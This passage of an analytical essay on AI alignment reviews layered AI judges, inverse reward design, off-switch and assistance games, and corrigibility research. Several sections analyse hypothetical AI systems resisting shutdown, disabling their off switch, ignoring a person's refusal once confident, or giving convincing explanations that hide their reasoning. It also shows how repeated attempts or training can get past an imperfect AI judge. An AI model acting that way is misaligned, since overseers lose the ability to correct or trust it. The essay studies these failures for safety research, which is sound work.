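Another way to layer judges is to have several of them check the same statement and accept it only if they all do. If each misses a faulty statement with probability m, and their errors are independent, the chance that n checkers all miss it is

mⁿ

For m = 0.3 and n = 4, this is 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, so fewer than 1% of faulty statements get through.

Now suppose that a fraction s of faults is invisible to all the checkers, perhaps because they all learned the same misreading from similar training data. Those faults always get through. The other 1 − s get through only if every checker happens to miss them, so the total is

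s + (1 − s)mⁿ

With s = 0.1, four checkers miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.107 of the faulty statements, about 13 times the earlier 0.0081.

| Checkers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 10% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

Doubling the number of checkers from four to eight lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point. Halving the shared blind spot from 10% to 5% would lower the miss rate for four checkers to 5.8%. Replacing one checker with a different kind, such as a person judging examples or a search for counterexamples, is therefore usually better than adding another of the same kind. Extra checkers also wrongly reject more good statements. If each rejects 5% of them independently, four together reject about 19%.

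Testing checkers on statements already known to be faulty can show whether they share a blind spot. In the last column of the table, one checker misses 37% of these statements. If two checkers with that rate were independent, 13.7% would get past both, so a measured figure of 18.1% would show that they tend to miss the same ones. But this test works only with faults that people have already found by other means.

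Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on four-option questions, and less often on questions with more options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Better models would therefore lower m but might not lower s. The study used mostly multiple-choice questions, so the 60% cannot simply be used as s for judges of specifications.

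### How well models judge formal statements

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared an AI judge with human experts. The test material was miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. Two specialised models, Herald and Kimina, translated the problems into Lean, and the judge used a round trip through English to decide whether each translation was faithful. On the test half of the original collection, the verdicts were:

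| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the AI judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict. It accepted fewer translations than the experts in seven of eight comparisons, some of which used other versions of the problems. With up to 128 attempts, it was far too lenient. The extra attempts raised Herald's score by 48 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 7 according to people.

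A likely reason is that 128 attempts give a bad translation many chances to get past the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts only 3% of bad translations. If a model produces 128 of them for one problem, and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is

1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 98%

Even the four independent checkers above, that together miss only 0.8% of faulty statements, would let at least one of the 128 through about 65% of the time. A judge that is accurate on single statements can therefore be nearly useless when a system keeps trying until something passes. Training a model against a judge is the same kind of search, with many more attempts.

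A judge can also learn from known errors. In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 put 28 kinds of mistakes into correct Lean statements. A second model checked that each mistake was of the intended kind, and the team then trained a small model on the results. Finally, people read a sample of 200 labels and found 98% of them correct.

The trained model had an F1 score of 0.88 at deciding whether a statement was faithful. F1 combines *recall*, the share of faulty statements that the judge flags, with *precision*, the share of flagged statements that really are faulty. A judge that never raised a false alarm could score 0.88 while missing 21% of the faults, and a judge that caught every fault but raised many false alarms could get the same score. We therefore can't work out m from the score alone. The mistakes in the test were also planted by another model, and translators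 may make other mistakes by accident. In one example that Wang and colleagues give, every other automatic method they compared accepted a faulty statement or confirmed only that its syntax was right. They chose the example to make that point, but it still shows a blind spot that those methods share.

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to translate the 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook into Lean, with mathematicians rather than an AI judge making the final decisions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced at least one statement that Lean could process for 95.5% of the exercises, but Claude Opus 4.7 judged only 51.2% of Codex's files faithful. Lee and colleagues have not calibrated this judge against experts, so they use its scores only to compare translators. Two mathematicians must approve each statement before it enters the collection, which had 430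 exercises at the time of the paper. The team found this review the most laborious part of the project.

### Checking whether a text can be read consistently

An AI system could also check its own understanding of the rules it follows. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that one version of this task is computationally hard. In this version, the system is given a finite list of ambiguous terms, each with exactly two possible meanings, and explicit constraints on which meanings can go together. It must determine whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

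Young's example has three principles:

- "Be helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- "Be honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Protect privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

A system that does whatever users ask needs a record of the conversation, so it cannot also refuse to keep one. A system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what they asked for.

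Three terms with two meanings each give eight combinations, and n terms give 2ⁿ. Young shows that any problem in 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, can be written as such a list of terms and constraints. A fast method for every list would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Young concludes that a system that answers quickly in a complex case cannot have checked its reading completely.

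That conclusion is too strong for most real rules. The proof concerns the worst cases as lists grow, and a computer can try all of the about one million combinations for 20 ambiguous terms almost instantly. Checking a reading that someone has already proposed is also easy, however long the list.

A consistent reading is not necessarily the intended one. In Young's example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and the proof does not cover how to choose among them. Both readings of "remove duplicates" are also consistent, but the programmer wanted only one.

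### Rules that one model follows and another grades

AI companies now publish long statements of how they want their systems to behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. Much of it concerns whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves the model to weigh them.

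Models read these texts both to follow them and to judge whether other answers comply. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with its safety rules. One model is given the relevant rules and writes answers, and a second model, also given the rules, grades the answers. Training then rewards high grades. Anthropic likewise has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

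The grader checks an answer against the text, so grading is closer to verification than to validation. If the writers left out an exception they would have wanted, both the model and the grader will leave it out when they follow the text, and the answer will get full marks. Young adds that the graders' verdicts are approximations, so a model trained on them learns an approximation of an approximation.

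Disagreement between models can still expose faults in the specification. Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In over 70,000 cases, the models differed substantially in which value they favoured.

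They then graded five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often in cases where the 12 models disagreed strongly. Some of these shared failures involved principles that contradict each other, so no answer could comply. The graders, three models from different companies, also disagreed. They read the same rules and answers, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

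Part of that disagreement is probably due to careless grading, and part comes from ambiguous rules. More graders would help with the carelessness. To resolve the ambiguity, the people who wrote the rules have to look at the disputed case and say what they meant, or make a decision if they had never considered it.

### Errors from one level to the next

Defenders of layering reply that the judges can be imperfect as long as the lowest step is reliable and errors do not grow on the way up. Leike and colleagues compare this to proof by induction, in which a statement holds for every number if it holds for the first and if, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

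A simple model shows what "do not grow" requires. Let each level add new errors in a fraction a of cases, and pass on the errors of the level below multiplied by b. Then the error rate at level k is

eₖ = a + b × eₖ₋₁

With a = 2% and no errors at the start, five levels give these results:

| b | What happens to inherited errors | Error rate after five levels | With more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
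| 0.5 | The next level corrects half | 3.9% | Never above 4% |
| 1 | They pass on unchanged | 10% | Rises steadily |
| 1.5 | Each causes more errors above it | 26.4% | Rises faster and faster |

The outcome depends on whether b is below 1. Leike and colleagues left that open in 2018, and the single-step games of Engels and colleagues do not measure it. The available evidence comes from short chains. Earlier publications reported an accuracy of about 97% for the best translator of miniF2F problems and about 71% for a leading prover. Multiplying those rates suggests that the two together should have solved about 69% of the problems, but Ospanov and colleagues measured 34.8% after people compared the proofs with the original problems. The earlier figure for the translator came from an AI judge, and many of the benchmark's own formal statements were easier than the problems they represented.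 Researchers had not noticed either fault while they scored each part separately.

The evidence on the lowest step is better if the step is small. Most programmers in Fakhoury's study could judge a single test correctly, but those in Kaufman and Murali's study missed half the faulty assertions. Debate is designed to give people small questions, like whether a single test is correct. It cannot help when both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might keep their false beliefs whatever the debaters said.

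A reliable lowest step is also not enough if people take it only once. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model on human feedback, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could correct the reward model's mistakes as the agent found them. When AI judges are layered, each level trains against the one below, so people would have to keep checking examples at every level.

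## Treating the statement as evidence of intent

Designers can have a system treat any written statement as one piece of evidence about what a person wants, rather than as a fixed standard they have to keep checking. The system starts out uncertain about what she wants and also learns from her later corrections, so no statement has to be final.

Take some invented figures. Of the programmers who want something done about repeated numbers, 80% want to keep one copy of each and 20% want every copy gone. The words "remove duplicates" come from 90% of those who want one copy kept and 45% of those who want every copy gone. A system that has only these words should put the odds at

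0.8 × 0.9 : 0.2 × 0.45 = 8 : 1

in favour of keeping one copy. If the programmer then rejects [1,2,3,4], and people give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the odds become 8 : 9. A second rejection, on another list and with an independent chance of error, makes them 8 : 81. Unlike TiCoder, this system can recover from a single slip by the user.

The method needs someone to supply numbers for how common each intent is, how people phrase it and how often they make mistakes.

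### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions, the numerical objectives that many AI systems maximise. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her objective covers the terrain she expects, which is dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, and if it takes her objective literally, it may drive straight in.

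The method assumes that Alice probably wrote an objective that produces good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. Let w′ be the objective she wrote, M the setting she wrote it for, and w a candidate for what she really wants. Then

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × r) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before Alice writes anything, and r is the expected reward, measured by w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in M. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. If it is 0, her text carries no information. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective she could have written, so dividing by it gives the probability that someone who wants w would write w′.

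Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that Alice can write only "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass". In M, the behaviour she wants scores 1 and the other behaviour scores 0. With β = 2, a designer who wants dirt writes "prefer dirt" with probability

e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 88%

and a designer who wants grass writes it by mistake 12% of the time. M contains no lava, so neither figure depends on what the designer thinks of lava.

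| What Alice really wants | Before she writes | After she writes "prefer dirt" |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt over grass, lava harmless | 25% | 44% |
| Dirt over grass, lava disastrous | 25% | 44% |
| Grass over dirt, lava harmless | 25% | 6% |
| Grass over dirt, lava disastrous | 25% | 6% |

The probability that she prefers dirt rises from 50% to 88%, while the probability that lava is disastrous stays at 50%. Similarly, both readings of "remove duplicates" return [1,2,3] unchanged, so if the programmer tries her postcondition only on lists without repeats, her approval is no evidence about which reading she meant.

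A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 1 point, and the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of candidate objectives and plan for the least favourable ones. Here the least favourable value is −10, which gives the shortcut a net loss of 9 points, so the robot goes round.

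This kind of caution needs a baseline, because rewards have no natural zero. If staying put counts as 0 under every candidate reward, the robot stays put whenever the candidates disagree enough. Of the baselines the team compared, the terrain the robot would have covered in training worked best, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that inferred Alice's objective avoided lava far better than the one that took her text literally, even when it received only 50 raw numbers about each cell and had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

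No people took part, and the simulated designer made only simple errors with no systematic bias. The cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. The true objective, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer "knows implicitly" what the true objective is. That assumption is doubtful when people form a preference only after someone asks.

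### When asking pays

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both aim to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small version. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

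*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-invented the game. A robot must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

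Write G for the expected gain, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value when positive. Let L be the expected loss, worked out the same way for negative U. For the hotel, G = 18 and L = 8. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and asking is worth G. Asking therefore beats the better alternative by

min(G, L)

This is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

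The result also depends on the person choosing well. If she allowed the action at random with probability p, asking would be worth p × (G − L), which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can already choose the right action and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

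Adults make mistakes too. Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which is more than the value of acting at once only if

ε < L / (G + L)

| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

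In Fakhoury's study, programmers who judged tests still got 16% of their tasks wrong. A robot in the situation described in the second row that expected errors at that rate would book without asking, or might ask and then ignore the answer. Neth points out that with an error rate of 2%, the robot's best choice is to book even if it hears Alice refuse.

Ignoring her is reasonable if the robot's initial estimate of her preferences was reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get that estimate right. Neth concludes that they must now specify the prior, the probabilities the robot starts with, and that this is presumably as hard as specifying the reward. That seems too pessimistic about the early stage, before the robot has learned much. The robot tolerates many more errors in the first row of the table than in the second, so designers who are unsure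 can give it a wide prior and accept that it will ask more often. Neth's objection becomes stronger as the robot learns and becomes more certain.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the system has and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the system's choice depends on five statistics. The person and the system still have the same information about everything except U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets them observe different things. The system can always defer if the person observes everything it observes, but it has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the person observes. Between these extremes, obvious remedies, such as letting the system communicate more, can make it defer less.

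### Three explanations of one behaviour

All these calculations use a model of how people's choices reflect their wants, such as the exponential for Alice's writing or the error rate for her answers. That model is itself a specification, and it can be wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a system cannot learn this model from people's behaviour alone.

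They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose the observer can perfectly predict how the programmer would respond to any output. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | What she wants | Her response to [1,2,3,4] | How to help her |
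|---|---|---|---|
| She picks whatever scores highest | R: every repeated number gone | Rejects it | Return [1,3,4] |
| She picks whatever scores lowest | −R: the exact opposite | Rejects it | Return anything but [1,3,4] |
| She responds in a fixed way | Nothing | Rejects it | Any output will do |

Further observation cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they predict the same response in every situation. If she says "I wanted the repeated numbers gone altogether", that is one more piece of behaviour that each explanation accounts for.

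Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The second explanation differs from the first by only two changes of sign, which turn R into −R and reverse the planner, so it is about as simple. The third consists of little more than her behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce, so no other can be much shorter.

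An explanation that people would find reasonable probably has to be longer. For example, it would include how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable explanation has to be longer, and their arguments for this are informal. The result about −R does not depend on the conjecture.

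They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rationally they act, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

This doubt, like Kripke's about "plus", applies to all understanding of other people, so it is no special reason to distrust machines. A system can simply assume that the programmer doesn't always pick what she wants least, since nobody seriously believes she does. Ordinary mistakes are harder to handle. If she approves `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))`, she may want equal counts of distinct values, or she may have misread the line. Experiments have measured how often programmers misread assertions, but the researchers could count the errors only because they already knew the right answers. So data can improve a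 model of human error once people have agreed, for some cases, on what counts as an error.

Even with a correct model, one action may suit several goals. A person who dislikes grass always walks on dirt, while a person who doesn't mind it takes either path equally often. If both kinds are equally common, one walk on dirt raises the probability that the walker dislikes grass from 50% to 67% and no further, however carefully she chooses her route. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling and proposes that the two sides cooperate, with the person choosing actions that reveal her goal and the system interpreting them on that basis. If people who don't mind grass would step on it to show this, a walk on dirt becomes much stronger evidence of disliking grass. The programmer cooperates in this way when she offers [1,2,3,2,4] as her example instead of [1,2,3].

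### A sign error

Designers can also make plain programming mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens then. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In one of his games, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth

2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 points or −50. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign where the minus should be.

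If the code is wrong and θ is 1, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 points, takes it, and loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases. An order to shut down doesn't help, because the robot learns about θ from the order, but with the faulty code it chooses the risky action for either value. The robot has no uncertainty about the sign, so it has no reason to defer to anyone about it.

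Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This earns 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The rule fails if the robot can take a route where the button is unavailable, because a faulty robot will take it. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight extra benefit.

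Carey wants a system that obeys a shutdown order as long as one small verified module is correct, even if there are errors in the prior or the reward function. Proof assistants rely on a small kernel for the same reason. But a kernel only has to check the files it receives, while this module has to control a system that may gain from bypassing it.

### After the system has learned everything it can

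Asking is worthwhile because the robot's plan might be bad, and L measures that risk. As the robot learns what Alice likes, L shrinks, and so does L / (G + L), the highest error rate at which asking is still worthwhile. Once the robot has learned all it can, it may have no reason to defer, a problem called *fully updated deference*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came up with this objection to the assistance games of Russell's group at Berkeley.

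Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI system that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the colour, so people's answers would influence which colour it chooses. But if it assigns zero probability to people not wanting paperclips, no answer can change its plan to make them.

The problem can also arise before a system has finished learning what people want. If it expects to learn this by other means, it may do better to disable its off switch first, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the inventors of the off-switch game had pointed this out themselves.

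Defenders of assistance games reasonably reply that a fully updated system knows what people want if its prior included the true goal and its model of human behaviour was right. It should then resist a mistaken order, as the car should resist the toddler's. If the system reaches the wrong conclusion, the fault lies in the prior or the model, and calling this a problem of deference obscures the cause. Some defenders add that a system may remain uncertain for as long as it matters, while researchers improve their models of human error.

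The reply is logically sound, but it gives up what made the approach attractive. People want an off switch because the prior or the model may be wrong, but the robot stops deferring once it becomes confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a better system, which would treat its whole formula for learning from its programmers as possibly wrong. It would let them correct its behaviour instead of extracting every update the formula allows and then ignoring them. This doubt could not be one more uncertainty to average over, and the article describes it as hard to formalise.

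A prior still leaves more room for error than a fixed statement, because it only has to include the right goal among the possibilities. It can also cover a very large number of goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that gave effective help in the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals would take about 1,330 yes/no questions, even if each answer halved the possibilities, so such a program has to learn mostly from what the player does. This does not test what happens when the right goal is missing, because designers can define every possible goal in advance in a game.

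It is unclear how far any of this applies to current language models. The theorems concern agents that hold explicit probabilities and maximise expected utility, and Neth observes that nothing in the design of these models obviously corresponds to such rules.

### The Specification Trap

The philosopher Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader argument against writing values down. He considers every method that optimises a system towards a formal account of human values, whether a reward function, a set of written principles or an estimate of someone's utility. No such method, he argues, can by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. He has three premises:

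- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, as David Hume argued.
- Some values have no common scale, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single ranking of outcomes can represent them all.
- A powerful system changes the world, and this changes what the words for values mean.

Hume's point matters less for intent than for ethics, because what the programmer wanted is a fact about her. Evidence can bear on that fact, given the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Validation does not address whether she ought to have wanted it.

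Berlin's point would defeat a method that needs a complete ranking, but some methods don't need one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies assistance games in which some options have no ranking relative to each other. Spizzirri answers such proposals by saying that the system must still pick one action, so it has to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. An arbitrary choice is harmless if the person accepts all the options, as with [1,3,4] and [4,3,1] when order doesn't matter. But Spizzirri's argument has real force in Young's triage example, where an arbitrary choice is not harmless because some patients have to wait whatever the system does.

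To support the third premise, Spizzirri imagines developers who train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. The word "transparent" now covers both these explanations and accurate ones, a distinction the developers had no reason to make when they wrote it. Spizzirri says that updating the text only turns a static trap into a moving one. But a text that always needs updating is dangerous only if the updates come too late or introduce errors as fast as they remove them, and he does not show that this must happen. It depends on whether people can notice a failure, revise the text and survive in the meantime, as Smith said of learning from any model.

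Spizzirri's argument rests mostly on how the three problems combine. Learning values from data requires values that agree with each other, settling conflicts between values requires a basis for weighting them, and any fixed solution requires concepts that stay the same. He concludes that each problem can be solved only after the others. That would stop someone who tried to solve them completely one at a time, but people could improve partial answers to all three together.

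He claims that current methods can achieve only so much, not that they are useless. His alternative is to create conditions in which a system develops values through interaction. He admits that designers would still have to specify the architecture, the training environment and the criteria of success, and that checking the resulting values would be at least as hard as checking specified ones. The criteria of success are themselves statements of intent, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other such statements. He prefers this approach because he thinks people can study and reduce the risks of development, whereas failures of specification are structural. But people have also studied and reduced failures of specification, for instance by correcting the Lean benchmarks. He leaves the evidence for his own approach to later papers.

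### Keeping the system correctable

If no statement is final, people need to be able to correct the system after it has started work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition, which calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents would by default have reasons to resist.

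To get this cooperation, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system separate values for obeying the person, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, in addition to its task. It does not rely on the system being uncertain about what the person wants. The value for the switch is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The paper proves that, in a single round, the system will wait and preserve the switch even where maximising the expected task reward would lead it to act.

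People can validate "the switch works" much more easily than a full account of what they want. But someone still has to connect the phrase to the physical world, and an indicator for the switch could mislead them, as the control panel at Three Mile Island misled its operators.

*Core Safety Values* also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. A system that accepts every correction can still do harm between corrections, and a helpful system can refuse to stop. So someone has to notice when a correction is needed. *The Oversight Game* treats this as a problem of limited attention and studies when people should step in, without trying to learn what they want.

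Training could also produce corrigibility directly. *The Veto Variable* discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training would plausibly make corrigibility stable. Whether the habit of deference would persist in situations unlike the training remains open.

Corrections are most useful when people can undo the mistake. A programmer who receives [1,2,3,4] can object and run the program again. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which a system's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Nobody could undo that, so the system would have to ask first, but it may not ask if it is confident enough in its estimate of what people want.
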